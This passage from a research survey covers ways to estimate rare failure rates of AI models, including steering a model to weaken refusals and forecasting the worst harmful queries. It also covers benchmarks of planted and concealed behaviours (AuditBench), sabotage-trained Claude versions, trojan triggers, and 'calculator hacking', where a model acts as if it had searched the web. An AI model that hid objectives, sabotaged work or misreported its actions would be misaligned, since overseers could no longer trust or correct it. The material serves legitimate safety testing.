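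In the runs that miss the second region, the estimate is 3.2 in 100,000, but the weighted 95% upper bound is about 180 in 100,000. That bound is valid but about seven times the true rate. If none of the 5,000 random samples failed, applying the rule of three to those samples alone would give a tighter bound of 60 in 100,000.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on two simulated control systems. The first was a car's adaptive cruise control, which failed in 0.845% of cases, mostly in a small region near the edge of the permitted starting conditions. As the number of samples increased, the weighted bound approached the true rate much faster than the bound from random testing did.

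The second system was a quadrotor drone with a failure rate of about 1.37%. The learned failure region missed some failures, and the researchers drew only 15% of the samples from it. With a million samples, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the random-testing bound was 1.43%. Failures in both systems are far more common than the one-in-10,000 events that concern testers of language models, so these results do not show how well the method works on much rarer failures.

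In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) use a different safeguard. They mix in a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces more samples far from the centre than the reference distribution does. These samples can help find failures that random sampling would hardly ever reach. The heavy-tailed distribution's share shrinks as the search proceeds, so the search is more likely to find an undiscovered region early than late.

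### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on a language model's responses and hold the input fixed. They estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it is harmful. Instead of sampling thousands of responses from the target model, they sample from an altered copy that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful response then counts as

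weight = probability of the response from the target model / its probability from the altered copy.

They create the copy by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes and requires no further training. For harmful requests, the steering weakens the pattern of activity associated with refusing.

A language model writes a response in small units called tokens, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Small differences between the two models therefore multiply. If the copy makes each of 300 tokens 2% more probable, the response becomes about 380 times as probable, and its weight is about 1/380. When weights vary this much between responses, the estimate is unreliable.

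Angell and colleagues limit the variation in two ways. They can have the altered copy write only the beginning of a response and the target model finish it, so that the later tokens do not affect the weight. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at every token, but this gives weaker protection than an ordinary defensive mixture. With an equal mix, each token can at most double the weight, so ten tokens can multiply it by up to 1,024.

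Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also makes the copy less like the target. To find a good compromise, the researchers tried many settings on 10% of the requests and chose the one with the best expected precision. They used that setting for all requests to a given model.

On the 313 harmful requests, 1,000 weighted responses generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer responses than with ordinary sampling. They could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 weighted responses. At that rate, 500 ordinary responses would have a 4.9% chance of including at least one failure.

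They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in response to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

The comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures, because it leaves out every request with no failures among its 10,000 ordinary responses. In the repeated-sampling test, about 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B had none. Even where ordinary sampling found failures, its estimates were not always precise, since ten failures in 10,000 responses are compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. For one request to Phi-4, the weighted estimate was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

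The method can also miss responses that begin with a refusal but then give the harmful content anyway, just as sampling around 4 misses failures below −3.5. The target model might sometimes write such responses, but if steering almost eliminates refusals, the altered copy will rarely write them, and the estimate will usually leave them out. Franco found such responses in a manual check of another model, Fable 5.1.

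An accurate estimate for one input may not apply even to a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to bypass the target model's safety training. Rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's probability from about 1 in a million to 19%.

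To estimate a failure rate across many inputs, testers have to draw inputs from the reference distribution and average each input's elicitation probability. Sampling responses more efficiently does not help them find a rare input. If one input in 10,000 caused all the failures, a random sample of 313 inputs would include it only about 3% of the time.

The method needs access to the target model's internal activity and token probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. The judge's errors also carry over into the estimate, and a false alarm can have a large weight. The experiments covered only single responses from models without a separate reasoning stage. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and to longer conversations, though longer conversations would also require a model of how users reply.

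### Raising the severity threshold in stages

Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, varies the input instead and needs only the target model's responses. It estimates the probability that an input from a specified distribution produces a response above a severity threshold. In most of the experiments, the target always chose its most probable next token, so the same prompt always gave the same response.

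RareTrap uses an artificial distribution of prompts rather than a sample of what people write. For each prompt, it draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into 40 tokens, using the numerical representations of tokens in a second language model, called the surrogate. Small changes to the numbers can therefore produce related prompts, and the probability of every prompt is well defined.

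RareTrap then uses *subset simulation*, an engineering method that Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001. It divides one rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts, run them and measure the severity of each response.
2. Set a threshold that the most severe 10% reach, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make a series of nine small random changes to the numbers behind each kept prompt. After each change, move to the new prompt only if its response still reaches the threshold, and otherwise count the previous prompt again. This gives 1,000 prompts, including the original 100.
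4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until at least 10% of the prompts reach the target severity.

The estimated probability is

p₀^(m − 1) × n/N,

where p₀ is the share kept at each stage (here 0.1), m is the number of stages including the first, N is the number of prompts per stage and n is the number in the last stage that reach the target severity.

For example, the researchers estimated how often Qwen3-14B would write at least 20,000 tokens, using the model as its own surrogate. The first threshold was 440 tokens and the second was 645. In the third stage, about 331 of the 1,000 prompts produced responses of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1² × 0.331, or 0.33%. This took 2,800 tests, because each stage after the first needs only 900 new ones. Staging was not essential here, since the same number of random tests would have produced about nine failures.

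The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. RareTrap used 3,700 tests to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a medium reasoning setting, had a 2.3 in 10,000 chance of producing a response of at least 6,000 tokens. The same number of random tests would have had a 42% chance of finding no such response. Estimating a probability of 1 in a million would take about six stages and 5,500 tests, if every stage worked well.

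Eshra and colleagues studied long responses and extreme repetition in ten open-weight models, and long responses in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared RareTrap with direct random sampling in four cases, running RareTrap five times in each. In each case, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. They make no claims about its accuracy at much lower probabilities, where they have no such comparison.

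The estimates depend heavily on the artificial distribution. With the same surrogate for all ten open-weight models, the estimated probability of writing at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which did so on all 200 prompts it received. Changing the surrogate lowered the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from 54.5% to 0.93%. Using 400 random numbers instead of 200 raised the estimate for Qwen3-14B from 0.33% to 1.3%.

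Eshra and colleagues therefore present these probabilities as controlled comparisons, not as rates in ordinary use. Even a comparison between models can change with the surrogate. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 exceeded the limit far more often than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 when each model served as its own surrogate, but less often than Mistral when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate for both.

### Why a lost region does not return

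Subset simulation can lose a group of failures in its first stage. It creates all later prompts by altering the ones it has kept, and it accepts a change only if the new prompt's severity score stays above the current threshold. If no kept prompt is in the region containing those failures, the search can reach that region only through a single change, because it cannot pass through prompts that score below the threshold.

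In the example with two failure regions, suppose severity increases steadily as the number rises towards 4, but on the other side does not rise until the number falls below −3.5, where it jumps to its maximum. In 79% of runs, the first 1,000 samples include nothing below −3.5, and the search then keeps only numbers above about 1.3. If each change to a number is limited to at most 1, as in RareTrap, the search can never reach the region below −3.5. Its final estimate will be about 3.2 in 100,000, an eighth of the true rate.

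In the other 21% of runs, at least one sample falls below −3.5. If there is only one, the search keeps it and makes about ten copies or variants in the second stage and 100 in the third. The estimate is then about 0.1² × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, nearly four times the true rate. The low and high estimates roughly balance over many runs, but either kind of run gives a badly wrong answer by itself.

Repeating the search helps only if at least one run finds the missing region. Five independent runs have a 31% chance of all missing it, and their close agreement would then make the estimate look reliable. Arief and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this problem in their two-dimensional simulation, where a similar staged method underestimated the failure rate by 30% to 40%. They explain that the precision of these methods depends on how freely the altered samples move through the set of possible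 failures.

Increasing the first stage from 1,000 to 10,000 samples reduces the chance of missing the second region from 79% to 10%. But the extra samples are ordinary random tests, so a region ten times as rare would need ten times as many samples to have the same chance of being found.

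## Forecasting failures beyond the test budget

Weighting corrects a failure rate only for failures that tests have found. Testers have to extrapolate to estimate the others. They can use the number of failure types seen only once to estimate the chance of finding a new type. Or they can measure how close the model comes to a particular failure on each input, and project how close it would come on many more inputs.

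### Counting the types seen only once

The statistician I. J. Good published the first method in 1953 and credited its central idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a team runs 2,000 independent tests, sorts the failures into types and finds 12 types that occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* is

chance that the next test reveals a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of tests = 12/2,000 = 0.6%.

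This works because the next test should have almost the same chance of revealing a new failure type as a test picked at random from the 2,000 had of revealing a type that the other 1,999 missed. If each test reveals at most one type, exactly 12 of the 2,000 tests revealed a type that no other test did, so the picked test had a 0.6% chance of being one of them. Researchers call the next test's chance of revealing a new type the *discovery probability*.

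A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many types are still missing by dividing the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. With 12 types seen once and four seen twice, it gives 12²/(2 × 4), or 18 missing types, which is better treated as a minimum than as a best guess. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives a related formula for what further tests should reveal. In this example, another 2,000 tests should reveal about nine of the 18 types and lower the discovery probability to about 0.3%.

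The estimate gives every failure type equal weight, so the 0.6% could be all trivial failures or include a catastrophic one. It also depends on how finely the team divides failures. If the 12 types were variants of three broader ones, the team could merge them into three types seen four times each, and the estimate would drop to zero.

### Remaining risk in software fuzzing

Fuzzing is automated software testing with large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer can run for weeks without crashing a program, and its users have to decide when to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as an ecology problem. Each input is like an animal caught in a survey, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. If no input has crashed the program yet, the first crash would count as a new species. The discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input belongs to a new species,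 is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash.

Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL for a week on a library that decodes images and found no crashes. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the discovery probability was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, that number had fallen to 95 and the probability to about 0.8 in a million.

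The estimated number of missing paths was less reliable. After 12 hours, Chao's formula gave about 1,430 missing paths, but AFL had found only about 450 more by the end of the week, so the estimate was probably about three times too high. After 24 hours, the formula gave about 110, and AFL found about 300 more by the end of the week, more than twice the estimate.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, but AFL keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more. Böhme also forecast what share of the program's statements the fuzzer would reach, and the errors were largest in the first half hour:

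| Time of forecast | Time forecast for | Predicted coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 62.7% | 65.9% |
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 75.1% | 83.7% |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| 10 hours | 20 hours | 96.9% | 97.1% |

Böhme attributes the jump after ten minutes to the fuzzer's adaptation, which the formula could not account for. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns, because the probability of finding a given error rises as the fuzzer adapts. A tester who relied on these estimators might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

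Red teams can produce the same bias by following up on the failures they find. Suppose the team in the first example tries variants of each of the 12 one-off failures until that type of failure recurs, which takes two tests per type. After 2,024 tests, no type has occurred exactly once, so the estimate falls from 0.6% to zero, even though the team has learned nothing about the types it has not seen.

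The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high, because one test can reveal many linked items at once, as Lee and Böhme (2025) point out in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. In their illustration, a single run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches over 1,000 new pieces of code. The Good-Turing estimate after 100 runs is then 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one item seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, which gives an estimate of 3%. On real programs, the median error of this estimator was a fifth of Good-Turing's. The correction would also suit tests of AI agents, since one long session can contain several related failures.

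### A bound that survives repeated checking

A team that re-estimates the discovery probability after every test and stops as soon as the estimate looks low enough will tend to stop on a lucky streak. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on this probability that stays valid no matter when the team stops.

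The proof uses an imaginary gambler who bets that the next test will not reveal a new type. To test whether the discovery probability is still at least 10%, the team multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 after each test with no new type and by 0.1 after each test with one. If the probability is at least 10%, the gambler gains nothing on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. If the gambler does reach that amount, the team can reject 10% as too high, with 95% confidence. Getting there takes 32 tests in a row with no new type, and each new type sets the gambler back by about 24 tests. Because new types are common early on, Li and colleagues average over many gamblers who start at different times and bet different amounts.

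They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A judge model's findings from these sessions formed 538 categories of failure. Their bound was tighter than the Good-Turing bounds they compared it with, but it still took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the discovery probability was below 10%. That is a modest assurance, because at most 21% of the sessions contained any failure.

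In one version, Li and colleagues used a cheap, imperfect judge and checked some of its verdicts against trusted labels. This version took 8,943 sessions but only 896 trusted labels to reach the same threshold. For an adaptive search, the bound holds only if testers know the probability of selecting each task and limit the weights, for example by mixing in random samples.

### Extrapolating from near misses

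Jones and colleagues forecast how likely one specified failure is to occur among many more queries, which can't be determined by counting failure types. They base the forecast on each query's elicitation probability, which can be informative even when no test has failed.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
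3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b, where S is the share of queries with a higher score.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for the score and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of many samples approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of S then falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

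For example, suppose that in an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts the top 1 in 100 at an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 1 in 1,000 at one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds about 0.41 to the score:

| Number of queries | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Evaluation set |
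| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Evaluation set |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the testers sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly see no failure. But they can forecast that 100,000 queries would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all now several generations old. In most experiments, the researchers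 computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires access to the model's token probabilities but no repeated sampling.

In a second set of experiments, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Some of the answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

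The baseline for comparison was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
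| Harmful information: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the worst harmful query, the line's forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error behind the 72% figure was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which implies that the other 28% of forecasts were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The probabilities were so small that even these misses were minor in absolute terms, but a developer could not count on that for another behaviour.

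The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time and the log-normal baseline 72% of the time. Going from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries cut the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude but barely changed the baseline's.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts of the worst query's probability had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when the highest probability in the evaluation set was used as the estimate.

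### Dividing a budget between two attackers

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which model should write a red team's queries. The team wants to find the query with the highest elicitation probability and can use either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Sonnet costs ten times as much, the same budget might buy 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. The team tries a small sample from each, then forecasts which full set would have the higher maximum elicitation probability. Extreme bandit algorithms such as ExtremeHunter also choose between sources by extrapolating the tail of each source's results, but they keep updating as new results come in.

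The forecast picked the better model in 63% of 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, and the choice therefore mattered most, the forecast was right 79% of the time. This makes it a modest aid to allocation.

### When the line is too low

The experiments favoured the method because the evaluation queries and the later ones came from the same generator with the same instructions. The later sets were also at most 1,000 times as large. Angell and colleagues applied the same theory to their reworded harmful requests and found that estimates from 30% of them reliably forecast the worst cases among the rest. This was an easier test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts paraphrases of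 the same request in both.

The forecast was less accurate on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

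They trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature can make it too low or too high, since the true scores may rise faster or more slowly than a straight line. The third cause, which always makes the forecast too low, is that the later queries include a rare, dangerous kind of input that the evaluation set lacks by chance. This last problem was unlikely to arise with Jones and colleagues' uniform queries, which may explain why their method underestimated less often.

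Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. The training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where a language model had to protect a password, and 14-fold in a simple navigation task. It also lowered the worst-case risk in both. But the training requires examples of the rare inputs, and an outside tester cannot retrain a developer's model.

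### Simulating deployment

A developer with enough real conversations can measure many failure rates directly instead of extrapolating. OpenAI does this by replaying earlier conversations through a new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues evaluated it on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the rates measured after release.

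Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts on which earlier models had failed predicted it correctly in seven. This is direct evidence that tests selected for past failures can be poor predictors of a new model's behaviour.

The simulation did less well against the simplest baseline, which assumes that the previous model's rates will continue. It came closer than the baseline for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on the 11 misbehaviours whose rates had changed substantially, coming closer for eight of them. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most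 of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not from changes in what users asked.

A public collection of chats was a usable substitute for OpenAI's own recent data for outside testers. Predictions based on the public chats were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's data.

The simulation complements the tail forecast because it covers the whole range of ordinary use and can reveal misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for. An automated audit of the simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. For failures too rare to appear in the sample, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling. They add that this would still miss failures that come from a model's new abilities if old conversations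 do not trigger them.

### Inputs the search never tried

Software engineers have long disputed whether test results can be extrapolated to untested cases. John Rushby argued in the 1990s that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave very differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme replies that the statistical methods do not require continuity, and that typical programs do not resemble the constructed counterexamples, in which one almost unreachable branch hides the fault. But Good-Turing and the tail forecast both work only if the unseen failures continue the pattern of the seen ones, within the set of inputs that the search can produce. A heuristic that removes one kind of input breaks that assumption without changing the results.

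Suppose the team with 12 one-off failures in 2,000 tests had used a heuristic that excluded every request involving files. If such requests make up 5% of ordinary use and a fifth of them would reveal a new type of failure, the chance of a new type in ordinary use is about 1.6%, not the estimated 0.6%. Another 2,000 tests with the same heuristic would lower the estimate to about 0.3%, but the true chance would still be about 1.3%.

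The tail forecast has the same problem. In the earlier example, the line predicted that the worst of 100,000 queries would succeed about once in 60 attempts. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a different kind that succeeds half the time. The evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast is too low by a factor of 30. A larger evaluation set would not help if the heuristic has removed that kind.

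## Testing search methods on models with known failures

Measuring recall at budget requires knowing how many failures a search missed, but testers can usually count only the ones it found. Researchers who want to measure recall therefore run search methods on models whose failures they already know. They can test every input in a small pool, plant failures through training, or use failures that someone discovered earlier.

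### Where the list of failures comes from

To compare search methods that choose inputs from a fixed pool, researchers can test the whole pool once, record which inputs fail, and calculate how many of those each method would have found with a smaller budget. For a language model, a few responses to each input are not enough to identify the inputs that can fail. In Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, five responses per prompt revealed only about half as many unsafe prompts as 150 did, but the larger run took about 850,000 responses. The results cover only inputs in the pool, so researchers cannot use them to evaluate a search method that writes its own.

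Planting a failure in a model lets researchers score any kind of search, because they know the failure exists regardless of which inputs the search tries. Planted failures also serve as positive controls, which testers need to interpret searches that find nothing. The drawback is that planted failures are artificial.

Failures discovered earlier are real, and there are now many to choose from. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw et al., 2026) reports more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour in language models, found with automated methods. But such a list contains only what earlier searches could find. Suppose a model has 60 failures that are easy to find and 40 that are hard, and a typical search finds 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. The first search produces a list of 56 failures. A second search of the same kind would find about 49 of those 56, an apparent recall of 87%,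 even though it finds only about 56% of all 100 failures.

Past failures can be an even poorer guide to new ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 15 incidents in a working system of AI agents. The audit in place before each incident would not have fully caught any of them, and in 12 cases it did not cover that kind of problem at all. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15. The audit would now score very well on those incidents, although nobody had tested it on unfamiliar ones.

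### How AuditBench hides its failures

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate a model with a planted objective, without telling them what it was, and three teams found it. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of the teams and 56 models instead of one.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others need a particular context. For example, a model may give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, or favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models in the main experiments are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

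Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one group of models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other group on 40,000 invented documents reporting that PRISM-4 behaves this way.

The document-trained models revealed their planted behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%, according to a post introducing the benchmark. The researchers therefore trained the models to hide the behaviour, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught a model to imitate responses that did not reveal it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalised responses that did, and it hid the behaviours better. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of hiding it gives four models per behaviour.

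The investigator agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target model and set its system prompt. In most configurations it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, not counting tool outputs, the agent must submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A judge model counts the run as a success if any guess describes that behaviour. The agent ran 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

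Because each model has one planted behaviour, the success rate is the average recall within the agent's budget. It is a poor measure of precision because wrong guesses don't lower it. The test also includes no clean models, so it can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one. The agent gets no credit for finding a problem that Llama already had.

### More evidence and fewer discoveries

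Ordinary chat succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three of the extra tools change how the target model produces text. Prefilling makes it begin a response with words the agent chose, user sampling has it write the user's message, and text completion has it continue a passage without any chat format. Each tool also has a *scaffolded* version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.

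| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Selected transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools may have done better partly because they ran more tests. A single call could return 100 responses without using up the agent's token limit. The researchers also tuned some tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have favoured those tools slightly.

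User sampling, which has the model write users' messages, can expose a hidden trigger. One model praised only Anthropic's researchers, but ordinary chat rarely revealed this because the agent had no reason to mention Anthropic. When the agent used the scaffolded user-sampling tool, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

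Other tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. They measured each tool's evidence separately by giving its outputs directly to a language model, then compared the results with the agent's success.

The agent never called the plain text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With this version of the tool, it found only about 15% of the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Another tool, which reads a model's internal activity, linked one target to the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong clue because the target had learned to cheat on programming tests by hardcoding the answers, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hardcoding. A search can therefore run the right test and record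 the right output but still miss the failure if the results need interpreting.

### What the Petri comparison measures

Petri is an open-source tool for automated testing. It starts from *seeds*, short instructions that describe a scenario. An attacking model turns each seed into a conversation with the target, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 frontier models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

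For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default seeds three times each, which produced about 318 transcripts per target model. They ranked the transcripts by the sum of the judge's scores for how concerning and how bizarre the target's behaviour was, and kept the top 50. The investigator agent could read summaries of these 50, open any of them in full, and still chat with the target as usual.

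All this extra testing slightly lowered the overall success rate, but the effect varied greatly between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

Petri's longer conversations gave the target more chances to give in to a mistaken user. On animal welfare, the agent lost almost as many successes as it gained on deference. The overall difference is only about 41 runs out of 896, so it depends heavily on which behaviours the benchmark includes. If another behaviour with the same results as deference had replaced animal welfare, the agent would have scored about 31.4% with Petri and 30.7% without it. Running the agent more often on the same 14 behaviours would not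 remove this uncertainty.

The filter may explain the lost successes. Concern for animals is neither very alarming nor very strange, so transcripts that showed it may have scored low. If six of the 318 transcripts showed the behaviour, a random selection of 50 would include at least one of them 64% of the time, but a filter that ranked all six in the bottom half would include none.

However, a filter can select only from conversations that took place. Sheshadri and colleagues emphasise the seeds, which were not designed to cover all the behaviours in AuditBench. Most of them give the target an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage. If no seed led to a conversation about animals, keeping all 318 transcripts would not have helped. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) likewise concludes that Petri's results can depend on the context its attacking model receives.

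Missing evidence alone cannot explain the drop from 60 successes to 37, because the agent could have ignored the transcripts and found the behaviour by chatting. When it read the summaries, it sent the target about a third as many probes as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used the probes to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised on its own. The seeds and the filter determined what the agent read, and the transcripts then distracted it from a search that had been working.

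A similar filter helped in another experiment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two benign versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Its automated report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts, including those rated most bizarre, and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

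Petri's scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but two of the three saboteurs did not stand out in their average scores, because even the benign models often behaved erratically. Selecting the extreme transcripts revealed the evidence that averaging had obscured. Filtering was easier here than in AuditBench, because sabotage is the kind of behaviour that a score for concerning behaviour is meant to detect, and none of the three models had been trained to hide it. The reader was also an experienced auditor rather than a small language model.

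AuditBench tested only one filter and one set of seeds, so it cannot show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers could give the agent either the 50 top-scoring transcripts or 50 random ones, from either the default seeds or seeds written for a wider range of behaviours. Comparing results across these four conditions would show the effect of each. Adding a condition with 50 transcripts from an unrelated model would show how much distraction alone reduces the agent's performance.

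### Finding the output without the trigger

An earlier competition, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, shows why a benchmark also has to define what counts as finding a planted failure. It used small language models with *trojans*, hidden triggers that make a model produce a particular harmful output. The organisers planted 1,000 trigger phrases in a model, ten for each of 100 outputs (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*). Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

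The organisers of the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition scored entries on how well the submitted phrases produced the target outputs and how closely they matched the planted triggers. The second score, called recall, measured overlapping words, not the share of triggers recovered. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that their winning team scored 97% to 98% for producing the outputs. No team identified the planted triggers. No team scored above 17% for matching them, and random guesses scored about 14% to 16% through chance overlaps.

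Other experiments in the challenge had similar results. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best run scored 98.7% for the outputs and 16.7% for the triggers.

The most successful methods repeatedly changed a phrase to make the target output more probable. Straznickas and colleagues started this search from the smaller model's real triggers. In about two thirds of cases, the search moved away from the real trigger to a phrase that made the target output even more probable.

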